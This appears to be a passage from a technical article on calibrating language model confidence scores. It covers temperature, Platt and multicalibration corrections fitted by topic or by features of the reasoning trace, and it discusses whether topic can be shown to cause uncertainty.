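A model's confidence can be corrected by topic even though subject matter is hard to separate from difficulty, answer length, format and recency. Suppose a chatbot answers tenants' legal questions, and its answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right 70 per cent of the time. Changing every such 0.90 to 0.70 makes the chatbot calibrated at that level, whether the errors come from gaps in its knowledge, details missing from the questions or something else. The correction works as long as the pattern of error is stable, but the cause matters when the pattern changes. If most of the errors arose because tenants did not name their country, and the chatbot began to ask for it, the answers might be right 90 per cent of the time and the corrected 0.70 would be too low.

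### One correction for all questions

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, the temperature *T*. It works on the odds, which are the confidence *c* divided by 1 − *c*:

corrected odds = (*c* / (1 − *c*))^(1/*T*)

A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. With *T* = 2, the corrected odds are √9 = 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75. Temperatures above 1 move confidence towards 0.5, and those below 1 move it towards 0 or 1. To choose *T*, researchers collect labelled answers (answers marked right or wrong) and find the value that gives the lowest average penalty on them. For multiple-choice questions, they divide the logits of all the options by *T*. As *Thermometer* (2024) points out, this never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

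Temperature scaling uses the same calculation as the temperature that controls sampling, but it usually comes after the model has answered. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead applies a fitted temperature to the token probabilities. It reports that confidence in the meaning of an answer then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

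In the odds formula, a confidence of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so no temperature can turn 0.90 into 0.40. Platt scaling removes this limit with a second number, *b*, which shifts every score up or down:

corrected log odds = *a* × log odds + *b*

Histogram binning sorts labelled answers into bins by confidence and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error. In the 100-answer example used earlier to calculate ECE, 0.50 would become 0.55, 0.70 would become 0.60 and 0.90 would become 0.82. The ECE on those 100 answers would then be zero, but new answers would still show some calibration error, because 20 to 50 answers per bin give only a rough estimate of accuracy.

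Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested such corrections on three sets of school mathematics problems. About 50 labelled answers were enough to reduce calibration error substantially, and the hardest set needed the fewest. Llama 3.1 8B got 82 per cent of the GSM8K problems right but only 35 per cent of those in GSMHard, a harder version. A random sample of 50 answers would therefore contain about 9 errors if drawn from GSM8K and about 32 if drawn from GSMHard, and measuring overconfidence requires errors. The best temperature was 1.82 for GSM8K and 2.37 for GSMHard, so even within one subject the right correction depends on how hard the questions are.

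### One correction per topic

A single correction cannot help when the errors in different topics cancel out. In the earlier two-topic example, a constant confidence of 0.80 is too low for biology and too high for law. The best temperature for the pooled questions is 1, which leaves the confidence unchanged. Fitting a temperature to each topic gives 0.47 for biology and 2.24 for law, which changes the confidence to 0.95 and 0.65, matching the accuracy in each topic.

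The price is that each topic gets only a share of the labelled answers. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin holds 100 answers if all topics share one correction, 10 if there are ten topics, and 2 if there are fifty. A rough calculation indicates when a bin holds enough. If the true accuracy at some confidence level is *p*, leaving the score at *c* gives a squared error of (*c* − *p*)². Replacing it with the accuracy of *n* labelled answers gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The replacement therefore helps on average only if:

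*n* > *p*(1 − *p*) / (*c* − *p*)²

For law in the example, this is 0.2275/0.0225, or about 10 answers. If the model's confidence in law were only 5 points too high, it would take about 91 answers. Temperature scaling needs fewer answers because it fits one number per topic instead of one per bin.

### Predicting a correction without labelled answers

A system fitted to many topics might predict the right correction for a new one. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits a temperature to each known domain, then trains a linear model that uses the classifier's internal features to predict the temperature for new inputs. *Thermometer* predicts a temperature for a new set of unlabelled questions.

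Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) predicted a whole correction curve in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. They had found that LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, was better calibrated on MMLU as a whole than on most of its 57 subjects. Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE), which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern also appeared on XNLI, a language-understanding dataset with more examples per domain.

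Their recalibrator, a smaller model called LLaMA-7B, reads 20 questions without their answers and predicts how accurate the large model will be above each of ten confidence thresholds. To train it, the researchers mixed subjects in different proportions, such as 80 per cent biology and 20 per cent history, and calculated the true accuracy above each threshold for 20,000 mixtures. Training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. The table gives the ECE of LLaMA-65B on new mixtures of MMLU subjects.

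| Correction | Labelled answers needed from the mixture | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0 | 0.099 |
| Temperature fitted to the mixture | 20 | 0.120 |
| Recalibrator | 0 | 0.074 |

Fitting a temperature to 20 labelled answers made calibration worse. The formula above roughly predicts this, since correcting an 11-point error can take about 20 answers even if they all have the same confidence. The recalibrator does better because it has already learned the usual errors for each kind of question and needs the 20 questions only to identify the kind.

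The model that predicts the curves had seen all the MMLU subjects in training. For XNLI, Li and colleagues held out ten domains, each a combination of a genre and a language. They used the predicted curves to choose confidence thresholds above which 90 per cent of answers should be right. The thresholds met that target in 74 per cent of the held-out mixtures, compared with 63 per cent for thresholds from a single curve. The held-out domains were only partly new, because their genres also appeared in the training data in other languages.

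No method can guarantee calibration on a new topic from unlabelled questions alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with two cases that have the same questions and the same confidence scores. The model is right 25 per cent of the time in one case and 75 per cent in the other. Any correction that uses only the questions and scores must give the same result for both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one. Predicted corrections therefore depend on the assumption that questions which look alike have similar errors.

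### The multicalibration algorithm

When confidence is corrected separately for each topic, a question that belongs to two topics can get conflicting corrections. Multicalibration is designed for such overlapping groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language model confidence in the 2024 paper *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. The basic algorithm has four steps.

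1. Round every confidence score to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, calculate the gap between accuracy and confidence, square it, and multiply by the combination's share of all labelled answers.
3. Find the combination with the largest result and replace the scores of its answers with their observed accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error in every group is within the chosen tolerance.

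Suppose that 200 answers all start with a confidence of 0.80.

| Subject of the question | Answers | Right | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | 80 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medicine only | 80 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both | 40 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The law group has 120 answers, of which 72 are right, an accuracy of 0.60. Step 2 therefore gives 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.024. The medicine group also has 120 answers, but 96 are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The first round therefore lowers the confidence of every law answer to 0.60, including those on both subjects. The medical answers still at 0.80 are right 90 per cent of the time, an error that the shared questions had hidden. Step 2 now gives 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.004 for these answers, and the second round raises their confidence to 0.90.

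Each replacement lowers the Brier score by the amount calculated in step 2, here from 0.208 to 0.184 and then to 0.180. The algorithm must eventually stop because the Brier score cannot fall below zero. When groups overlap, a later round can partly undo an earlier one, so the algorithm rechecks every group each round.

Some combinations contain only a few labelled answers, so their observed accuracy is mostly noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by correcting all scores above or below a given level together, using a curve like the one in Platt scaling. Their version also stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves, or when the next combination to correct is too small.

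The algorithms were tested on four open models that are now old. The table gives the average squared calibration error within some MMLU topics. The "single curve" is a Platt-like correction fitted to all questions together.

| Topic | Uncorrected | Single curve | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
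| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| History | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Mean of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

The improved algorithm reduced the squared error in law from 0.126 to 0.009, or from a typical error of about 35 points to about 9. But the single curve did almost as well without using topics, so most of the error must have followed a pattern common to many topics. Among the topics shown, the groups helped most in security. The basic algorithm did worse on average than the single curve, probably because of the noise in small groups.

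### Grouping answers by their reasoning

Correcting confidence by topic can leave large errors within a topic, so Fedorova and colleagues also grouped answers by properties of the reasoning trace. In their computer security example, described earlier, confidence corrected by topic was still far too high when the trace included a comparison of several plausible answers, and too low otherwise.

Fedorova and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B read traces written by Qwen3-8B and answer ten yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether the trace expressed uncertainty, retracted an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Gemma saw only the trace, without the original question or the correct answer. For comparison, an algorithm clustered the questions in each dataset into 27 to 42 topic groups. The researchers then ran the basic multicalibration algorithm with topic groups, reasoning groups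 or both. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions, with a standard error of about 0.004 for the corrected scores.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, all questions together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
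| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |

Using both topic and reasoning groups gave the best (lowest) score on every dataset, 4.5 to 15.0 per cent lower than with topic groups alone. On the first three datasets, nearly all the benefit came from the reasoning groups.

Reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, although the correction used no information about topics. On MMLU-Pro, the average squared calibration error within topics was 0.027 after ordinary histogram binning, 0.018 with reasoning groups and 0.015 with topic groups. Reasoning groups thus achieved about three quarters of the improvement that topic groups did. The share was about 60 per cent on TriviaQA, while the differences on MMLU were too small to be informative. One reason for the improvement is that the same kind of trace accompanies similar confidence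 errors in different topics. In six MMLU topics, among answers with an initial confidence above 90 per cent, ordinary binning left confidence too high when the trace expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not.

The results depend partly on which model reads the traces. With the small Qwen3-4B in place of Gemma, reasoning groups did about as well as topic groups on the first three datasets. But a large model is not essential, since groups based only on trace length and the frequency of expressions such as "perhaps" and "however" had a Brier score of 0.118 on MMLU, still better than topic groups.

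### Why PopQA is different

On PopQA, topic groups did better than reasoning groups, with a Brier score of 0.114 against 0.125. The difference was larger for calibration within topics, where the average squared error was 0.009 with topic groups and 0.032 with reasoning groups. The number of groups is unlikely to be the reason, because there were 37 topic groups on PopQA and 39 on MMLU.

PopQA consists of single-fact questions, many about obscure people and works, and Qwen3-8B answered only 21 per cent correctly. If the model lacks most of the facts, most traces may contain similar signs of doubt, which would make those signs less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The kind of fact requested could be more useful. The questions come from a small number of templates, such as those for a person's occupation or a film's director, and an occupation is easier to guess than a director's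 name. Topic groups can capture this difference, whereas a statement in the trace that the model is guessing does not show how likely the guess is to be right.

Reasoning groups did better than topic groups on TriviaQA, which tests recall, so the better grouping does not depend only on whether a task tests recall. The ten questions about the trace may also suit some tasks better than others. On BeaverTails, where the task is to predict whether people labelled a response unsafe, topic groups had a Brier score of 0.107 and reasoning groups 0.118. Adding five questions about safety reasoning improved the reasoning groups' score to 0.108. Questions written for factual recall might similarly help reasoning groups on PopQA.

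### Do corrections transfer?

A correction is reliable only for questions like those used to fit it. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by fitting a correction on one dataset and applying it to another, in all 12 combinations. The table gives the Brier scores for four of them.

| Fitted on → used on | Uncorrected | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
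| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |

Corrections based on reasoning groups transferred better than those based on topic groups. Questions about obscure people resemble few of the topics in MMLU, but signs of hesitation can occur in any reasoning trace. Even with reasoning groups, the correction from PopQA did harm on MMLU. It lowers confidence to suit PopQA, where the model is right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent on MMLU.

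Ma and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, corrections fitted on GSM8K reduced the calibration error on the harder GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard increased the error on GSM8K by about 0.2. Corrections can also fail to transfer between models. When the researchers fitted a correction to Qwen3-4B and applied it to Llama on the same GSM8K problems, Llama's calibration error rose by 0.46 to 0.66. A developer that replaces its model should therefore fit the correction again.

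Whether a correction fitted on one set of questions works on another seems to depend most on whether the errors in both sets have the same direction. Yeh and colleagues fitted Platt corrections for five open models on MMLU, on a reading-comprehension set and on TruthfulQA, then tried each correction on the other sets. They measured the results after rewriting the answers to express the corrected confidence in words. With confidence based on agreement between samples, the correction from TruthfulQA reduced ECE on MMLU by 62 per cent, while MMLU's own correction reduced it by 50 per cent. They explain that a set with only a weak tendency towards over- or underconfidence provides little to learn from, so a correction from a set with a stronger tendency in the same direction can work better.

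Another option is to train a separate model to estimate confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that such a model, trained on mathematical reasoning, remained well calibrated on factual questions. It outperformed an ordinary after-the-fact correction by a wider margin on those questions than on mathematics.

Afrin and Shihab compared transferred corrections with ones fitted to a few answers from the new domain. Eight small open models judged whether another model's answers were correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. The table shows the average change in the Brier score of these judgements and the share of cases in which the correction made the score worse.

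| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so the averages are more informative than any single result. Temperature scaling transferred better than Platt scaling, which has an extra parameter and can therefore fit the peculiarities of one domain more closely.

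Correction with sixteen labelled answers helped the judges, while correction with twenty left LLaMA-65B worse calibrated. This is probably because the judges had a much higher uncorrected ECE (0.393, compared with 0.109 for LLaMA-65B), and even a noisy estimate can reduce a large error. Four newer judges started with better confidence scores, and Platt corrections from another domain made their Brier scores worse in 55 per cent of cases.

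Better confidence scores do not always lead to better decisions. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. A Platt correction fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below this threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74 to 37 per cent and the expected loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Anyone who introduces a correction may also need to choose a new threshold.

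### Testing a topic first

Users of a chatbot rarely have labelled answers, but they can often check a few facts. Before asking how long a tenant in a small country has to contest an eviction, a user could ask when that country's current tenancy law took effect. Web search should be off, or the model may look up the answer. If the model declines or gets the date wrong, it has probably learned little about the topic, and neither its stated confidence nor agreement between its answers deserves much trust on the harder question.

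Passing the test is weaker evidence. If a model answers five such questions correctly, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its accuracy still runs from 57 to 100 per cent, and questions that are easy to check may also be easier to answer. When a model nearly always guesses instead of declining, the user has to check its answers, not just whether it replies.

The test also measures accuracy, which is a poor predictor of whether a correction will transfer. Afrin and Shihab compared the difference in accuracy between two domains with the effect of moving a Platt correction from one to the other. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The Brier score of the uncorrected confidence on 16 labelled answers predicted the error that remained after correction more dependably. The test is therefore more useful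 if it records the model's confidence in each answer as well as whether the answer was right.

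## Can a link between topic and uncertainty reveal its cause?

Reducing a model's errors on legal questions requires knowing what causes them, but correcting its confidence does not. More legal text in training could fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but it would not help when a tenant asks a question without naming their country.

### What would it mean for a topic to cause uncertainty?

A drug causes a patient's recovery if the same patient would not have recovered without it. This test is hard to apply to topics, because a question about evictions can't become a question about frogs and still be the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a similar case, a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of what changing a raven into a lizard would involve. If a cause must be something that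 could in principle change, being a raven can't cause an animal to be black. People who hold this view would instead attribute the color to the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the raven's pigment.

*Causal Diagrams* quotes a slogan for this view, "no causation without manipulation", but adds that the effects of sex, race or ancestry can still interest scientists. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl accepts that such factors have consequences and analyses them with structural causal models, which describe how each variable depends on its causes. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that the strict view would stop researchers from treating obesity as a cause of death. Defenders of the strict view reply that "the effect of obesity" is too vague, because exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently.

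For topics, one can largely avoid this dispute by asking what the topic stands for. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* describes this approach for country of birth, which might stand for skin colour and genes in a study of skin cancer. Similarly, "law" might stand for the amount of legal text in the training data, the details people leave out of legal questions, and the number of steps an answer requires, all of which could change while the topic stays the same.

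A researcher can also decide at random whether to give the model a law question or a biology question from a particular test. Any difference in average uncertainty beyond chance is then an effect of that choice. But the effect is of whole questions, including everything that tends to come with the subject. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes this problem for experiments in which people read different texts. Isolating the effect of one property requires an assumption called sufficiency, which is that whatever else in the texts affects the response is unrelated to that property on average. For example, an experiment might test whether mentioning military service makes a political candidate more popular. If some of the texts that mention service also say that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, the comparison no longer measures the effect of service alone. Legal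 questions that don't name a country can distort a comparison with biology questions in the same way.

### The paths from topic to uncertainty

The main paths are as follows, with each arrow meaning "affects".

- Topic → amount of relevant training text → knowledge gap → uncertainty
- Topic → details that people leave out → input ambiguity → uncertainty
- Topic → number of valid answers → output variability → uncertainty
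- Topic → number of reasoning steps and other kinds of difficulty → uncertainty
- Source of the questions → topic, difficulty and format
- Format, such as the number of answer options → uncertainty
- Topic and uncertainty → length of the answer

The source of the questions can be a confounder. If a test takes its law questions from a professional exam and its biology questions from a school textbook, the choice of sources determines both the subject and the difficulty. The model might then be less certain about law only because professional exams are harder.

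The list has no arrow directly from topic to uncertainty. Such an arrow would represent any difference in uncertainty between topics that remained after a researcher held all the other properties fixed, and it might only stand for a path that nobody thought of.

### A gap that disappears after adjustment

Suppose a test on two subjects contains recall questions, which ask for a single fact, and multi-step questions. For each kind of question, the model's average entropy is the same in both subjects, but the subjects have different proportions of the two kinds.

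| Kind of question | Average entropy (nats) | Share in law | Share in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.3 | 20% | 80% |
| Multi-step | 0.9 | 80% | 20% |

The raw averages are:

law: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

biology: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

The raw gap is 0.36 nats, but it vanishes when one compares recall questions with recall questions and multi-step questions with multi-step questions. If both subjects had equal numbers of each kind, both would average 0.60. A regression gives the same answer:

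entropy = 0.3 + 0 × (law) + 0.6 × (multi-step)

Here "law" is 1 for a law question and 0 for a biology question, and "multi-step" works the same way.

Adjusting for the kind of question requires both subjects to contain every kind. When Sychev and colleagues had a model label the MMLU-Pro questions, engineering had the most questions that needed many steps, while psychology and philosophy had almost none. A regression could still give an estimate for philosophy questions with many steps, but it would have to extrapolate from other subjects.

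### How adjustment can mislead

Adjustment removes only the effects of factors that a researcher has recorded. Suppose that law questions of each kind averaged 0.2 nats more uncertainty than biology questions of the same kind. If a third of the law questions omitted the country, and each omission added 0.6 nats, the omissions would explain the whole gap, leaving none to attribute to legal subject matter. Ho (2025) points out in *Regression adjustment for causal inference* that an observational study can never prove that no confounder is missing.

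The unrecorded factor can also be in the researcher's own software. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 MMLU questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In the first version of the paper, the open model GPT-oss-120B had an unusual pattern of results and an AUROC of only 0.53. The software had failed to find a confidence rating in 980 of the model's replies and entered 50 for each. With these values removed, the AUROC was 0.80.

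A second problem is that the adjusted factor may be a mediator. Legal rules often have exceptions, so a legal question may need more steps because it is about law. In that case, the subject raises uncertainty by 0.36 nats in the example, and the adjusted gap of zero means only that the whole effect passes through the number of steps. If the extra steps come from the choice of a harder exam, the adjusted gap is the better estimate of the effect of law. The entropies are identical in both cases, so one can't tell from the data which case holds.

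Ho illustrates this with a survey of 3,013 people in England. People who met a guideline for physical activity averaged 2.7 mmol/mol lower on a measure of blood sugar than people who did not. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the difference to about 1.7, and also adjusting for obesity reduced it to 1.5. Adjusting for obesity removes part of the effect of activity if inactivity causes obesity, but removes a distortion if obesity makes people less active, and the smaller difference does not show which is true.

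The third problem is adjusting for a consequence of uncertainty. Suppose that law and biology are equally uncertain, with half of the questions in each subject at 0.3 nats and half at 0.9. The model writes a long answer whenever its uncertainty is 0.9 nats or the question is about law. Among the long answers, law averages 0.6 nats, because all law questions get long answers, but biology averages 0.9, because only its uncertain questions do. Comparing answers of equal length has therefore created a gap of 0.3 nats between two equally uncertain subjects. Statisticians call answer length a collider here because it depends on both topic and uncertainty. Adjusting for the length of the question is safer than adjusting for the length of the answer.

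### How the choice of questions affects the comparison

Many benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience by Jackson and colleagues, keep only questions that current models find hard. This filtering can change the gap in average entropy between topics without any change in the model. Suppose a filter keeps all the multi-step questions in the example above but only a quarter of the recall questions. Of 100 biology questions, 20 of each kind remain, with an average entropy of 0.60 nats. Of 100 law questions, 80 multi-step and 5 recall questions remain, with an average of 0.86 nats. The gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.26 nats.

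Filtering can also create relationships that were absent from the original questions. Suppose models fail a question if it is obscure or badly worded, and these two properties are unrelated at first. If the filter keeps only the questions that models fail, every remaining well-worded question is obscure, while many of the badly worded ones are about familiar facts. Clear wording is therefore associated with obscurity in the final set. Inclusion in that set is a collider, since it depends on both properties.

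Jackson and colleagues also removed or rewrote ambiguous questions. One draft asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The revised version specified a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. This makes the marking fairer, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how much ambiguity contributes to uncertainty in ordinary legal questions. The writing rules also allowed legal questions to refer to specific sections of a law, while most questions could not depend on the details of a particular source. Some differences between law and the other domains therefore come from the benchmark's design.

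### From averages to single questions

A difference between topic averages may not hold for a particular pair of questions. In the example without the filter, law questions average 0.36 nats more entropy than biology questions, but legal recall questions average 0.6 nats less than multi-step biology questions. If every question had the average entropy for its kind, a random law question would have higher entropy than a random biology question in 64 per cent of pairs, the same entropy in 32 per cent and lower entropy in 4 per cent.

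Averages can also make two properties seem more closely related than they are. Suppose half of all questions are multi-step, and entropy has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats within each kind of question. The correlation between being multi-step and entropy is then 0.6 across individual questions. Across many large topics with different shares of multi-step questions, the correlation between that share and average entropy would be close to 1, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. A researcher with only the topic averages would greatly overestimate how well the number of steps predicts uncertainty on a single question.

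The same caution applies to averages over models. Cacioli sorted the MMLU questions into six groups of subjects and measured the AUROC of stated confidence in each. The average was highest in applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Applied subjects came first in all 500 random resamples of the questions, so their lead on MMLU is reliable. But the average ranking is a poor guide to any single model. Applied subjects came first in only 15 of the 33 individual models, and when Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, a model's pattern over the six groups in one half typically had a correlation of only 0.16 with its pattern in the other.

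### How much variation lies between topics?

Researchers can calculate how much of the variation in uncertainty lies between topics and how much lies within them. If *x*ᵢ is the entropy of question *i*, *m* is the overall average, and topic *t* has *n*ₜ questions with an average of *m*ₜ, then:

share between topics = Σ *n*ₜ(*m*ₜ − *m*)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

The first sum runs over topics and the second over questions. In the example, with equal numbers of law and biology questions, each topic average is 0.18 nats from the overall average of 0.60. The variance between topics is therefore 0.18² = 0.0324. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between recall and multi-step questions and 0.16 from variation within each kind of question. Differences between topics make up 0.0324/0.25, or 13 per cent, of the total variance.

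Topic accounts for 13 per cent of the variance, but this does not mean that it causes 13 per cent of the uncertainty. By the same calculation, the kind of question accounts for 36 per cent, and once the kind is known, topic explains none of the remaining variance. The share also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 per cent of the questions were about law, topic would account for only 5 per cent of the variance, even with the same model and the same gap between the topics' averages.

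Topic averages can differ widely even when topic accounts for a small share of the variance. Here the averages differ by 0.36 nats, or 0.72 standard deviations, although 87 per cent of the variance lies within topics. Conversely, testing many topics produces a positive share by chance. With 57 subjects and 1,000 questions, the expected share is about 56/999, or 5.6 per cent, even if the true averages are all the same.

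### Drawing the topic boundaries

Conclusions about a topic can depend on how the questions are divided. Suppose all the multi-step law questions in the example are about contracts, and all the law recall questions are about legal history. The average entropy is then 0.9 nats for contract law and 0.3 for legal history, compared with 0.42 for biology. Although the model is less certain in law overall than in biology, it is more certain in legal history.

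Cacioli's results illustrate the problem with real data. Subjects in the same group had no more similar patterns of AUROC across the models than subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.173 in both cases. If the six groups reflected natural divisions, subjects in the same group should have been more similar. When Cacioli compared individual subjects instead of groups, applied subjects still ranked higher on average than formal and scientific ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clear ranking of the six groups may therefore depend on how the subjects were combined.

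Using an algorithm to find the topics introduces further choices. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) tested this approach on texts that a treatment had made more formal. It used topic models, which group texts by words that tend to occur together, with 2 to 10 topics. The model with eight topics gave the strongest contrast, but the selected topics were hard to interpret and did not clearly correspond to formality or any other property of style.

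An algorithm may also find different topics in a different sample, and a researcher who tries many groupings will eventually find a striking difference in uncertainty by chance. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends splitting the data at random, using one part to define the categories and the other only to measure the effect. Here, that would mean defining the topics on one set of questions and comparing uncertainty across them on another.

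Questions on different topics can differ in difficulty even when they share the same wording. The benchmark in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses the template "Name one X that satisfies Y" in all six of its domains, but Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate and more confident in some than in others. The paper attributes the differences in difficulty to how the questions in each domain were constructed. Some questions had a narrow set of possible answers, while others allowed many similar candidates, such as people with overlapping terms of office.

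### Which studies can identify a cause?

The table lists study designs roughly in order of how directly they test a cause, starting with the weakest.

| Design | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Whether uncertainty differs between sets of questions | Sychev and colleagues compared 14 subjects |
| Adjusted comparison | Whether a relationship remains when recorded factors are held constant | Pan and colleagues related recall to document counts |
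| Matched questions | The effect of the property that differs between versions | The triplet study varied ambiguity and the number of valid answers |
| Manipulated difficulty | The effect of difficulty within one subject | LifeEval changed the margin allowed for a prediction |
| Controlled exposure in training | The effect of how often facts appear | Miao and Kearns trained small models on invented biographies |
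| Intervention on internal states | Whether changing a representation changes the answer | Che and Li copied feature values between questions |

For facts on which sources disagree, Pan and colleagues used one regression to separate the effects of the number of documents supporting the more common account and the number supporting the less common one. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the more common account was associated with a 14.2 percentage point increase in the share of answers that gave only one account, while the same increase for the less common account was associated with a 15.4 point decrease. A raw comparison using the total number of documents about each fact would have hidden this difference. Pan and colleagues describe the results as associations because they did not have access to most of the models' training data. Tracing a model's stated confidence to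 particular training documents has a similar limitation.

Intervening on a model's internal states can show that a feature makes the model abstain, but not why that feature is more active on legal questions. The size of the intervention matters too, as Che and Li showed by comparing steering with natural values.

Even a good experiment shows only that a property can affect uncertainty, not that it explains the difference between two topics. That also requires knowing how common the property is in each topic. If the effect is the same in both, then:

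contribution to the gap = effect of the property × (share in law − share in biology)

Suppose leaving out a necessary detail adds 0.6 nats in an experiment, and a survey shows that 30 per cent of real legal questions and 10 per cent of real biology questions leave out such a detail. Omissions would then account for 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 nats of the 0.36-nat gap. The contributions of different properties may not add up to the whole gap, because one property can change the effect of another. Still, combining an experiment with a survey seems the most practical way to explain a topic difference, and it requires no access to the model's training data.

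### An experiment to separate exposure from subject matter

To separate the effect of training exposure from that of subject matter, a researcher needs to control what a model learns. The researcher could invent a country with its own tenancy laws and animal species. Each legal fact would give the notice period for one type of tenancy, and each biological fact would give the length of pregnancy in one species. Each answer would be a single number of days, drawn at random from the same range for both topics, and the questions would be worded equally simply.

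The researcher would then randomly assign each fact to appear 1, 10 or 100 times in additional training text for an existing model. Two more copies of the model would be trained on the same facts with the frequencies rotated, so that each fact appeared once for one copy, 10 times for another and 100 times for the third. After training, the researcher would measure the entropy of each model's answers to every question. With 1,000 facts per subject at each frequency and a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the margin of error for a difference between subjects would be about 0.035 nats in each copy.

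| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Entropy falls with frequency and is the same in both subjects | Exposure matters, and subject makes no difference for facts this simple |
| Entropy is higher in law at every frequency | Something other than the frequency of the fact matters |
| Entropy falls faster with frequency in biology | The model learns more from each repetition in biology |

The second and third results could be due to the model's earlier training, since it may have seen far more biology than law. To check this, the researcher could repeat the experiment with small models trained from scratch on equal amounts of legal and biological text. If the difference disappeared, the likely cause would be that the original model had seen more biology overall.

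Invented facts like these leave out much of what might make law distinctive, such as exceptions and conflicting decisions. A second round could add exceptions to both subjects, such as a shorter notice period for furnished flats and a shorter pregnancy at high altitude. This would show whether exceptions raise uncertainty by the same amount in both subjects when exposure is equal.

### What topic comparisons are good for

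A link between topic and uncertainty can be useful even when its cause is unknown. A user knows the topic before the model answers, so a known difference between topics can help them decide which answers to check. In Cacioli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, in natural science. The run covered only 981 of the 1,500 questions, and patterns in individual models are generally unreliable, but the gap is too large to be sampling noise. Someone planning to use that model for scientific questions would have good reason to test it on them first.

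Topic comparisons also suggest causes worth testing. In the study by Pan and colleagues, models gave both accounts of a disputed fact for 32.1 per cent of questions about digital content and entertainment, but for 12.0 per cent of those about government and civic affairs. If exposure explains the difference, it should shrink when the facts compared have similar numbers of supporting documents in both fields.

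Correlational evidence can also count against a proposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even people who define causes in terms of possible interventions can use observational data to test causal claims. For example, Cacioli found that applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8 per cent, but the highest AUROC, meaning that stated confidence was most informative there. Within individual models, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across the six groups, with a correlation of 0.01. These results rule out the claim that lower accuracy always makes confidence less informative, although Cacioli notes that other differences between the questions could still matter.

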